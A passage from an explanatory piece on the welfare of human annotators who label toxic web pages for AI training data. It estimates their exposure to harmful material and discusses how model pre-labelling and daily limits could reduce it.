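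Rules on data quality don't necessarily protect these workers. The Chinese standard's section on annotators requires training, tests and a division of duties, but it doesn't mention psychological support or limit how much harmful material a person reads.

The methods that make labelling efficient also make it more unpleasant. A reader would find about 156 toxic pages among 4,000 random pages from FineWeb. Developers usually want labels for more difficult material, so they search for it first. About a third of the pages in Mendu and colleagues' test set were toxic, so 4,000 pages like those would include about 1,360 toxic ones. Some jobs also require people to write harmful text, as when the Hausa editors had to make softened answers harmful again.

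Developers can spare people much of this work by having models label the clear cases. People still have to judge the disputed pages and check the models, which involves reading some of the worst material. At a minute a page, one reader would need a little over eight working days for the 4,000 difficult pages and would see about 160 toxic pages a day. If the employer set a limit of 50 toxic pages a day, the same job would take 27 days. The reader could do other work for the rest of each day, so the limit would mostly just delay the job, and the developer could offset the delay by dividing the pages among several readers.
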